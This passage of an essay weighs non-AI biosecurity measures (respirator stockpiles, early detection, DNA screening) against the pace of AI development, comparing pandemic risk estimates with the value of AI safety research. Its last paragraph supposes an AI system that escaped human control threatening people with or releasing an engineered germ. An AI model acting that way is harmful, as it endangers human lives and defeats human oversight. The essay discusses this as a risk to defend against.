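Some non-AI protection could be ready within a year or two of a decision to pay for it. *The four pillars* set a target of late 2027 for its first three measures, but more than half of that time has passed and the American government has not ordered the respirators, so the measures will probably be late. There has been progress elsewhere. The 2026 federal budget includes money to develop a "Biothreat Radar", which SecureBio thinks could give the whole country reliable early detection if it is designed well, and the new rules on DNA screening take full effect in October 2027.

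Protection for the rest of the world would take longer. According to 80,000 Hours, the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity modelled the cost of respirators for essential workers worldwide at about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. Weapons inspectors are unlikely before the late 2030s.

A general AI system that could transform medicine might well arrive before the inspectors do. But its vaccines would still need trials and factories, so if an outbreak began the day after the system appeared, people would depend on masks already stockpiled.

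There is still a serious argument for building AI first. If an aligned superintelligence could remove the other dangers, humanity would have to survive only the arrival of AI, rather than engineered pandemics and then AI. But building AI sooner leaves less time for safety research. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese very tentatively guessed that each extra year of this research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point.

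Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics, spread evenly over a century, comes to about 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if all of that risk fell within the next ten years, it would be about 0.33 points a year, a third of the risk reduction McAleese thinks a year of safety research achieves. On these figures, waiting is safer than moving faster, and non-AI protection would make waiting safer still. Moving faster would be safer if safety research achieved much less than McAleese guessed, or if the biological risk were several times Ord's estimate and arrived soon.

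Economic growth may also change what governments are willing to buy. Bostrom summarises models in which societies spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. In one, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, humanity can already build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period. AI might provide that growth. But the United States can already afford respirators for its essential workers.

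An AI system that escaped human control might also threaten people with an engineered germ or use one against them, and it would not catch the disease itself. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that good defenses could make such weapons less appealing to future AI systems. Masks, filters and early detection would be most useful for this if people had them before anyone built a system that powerful.
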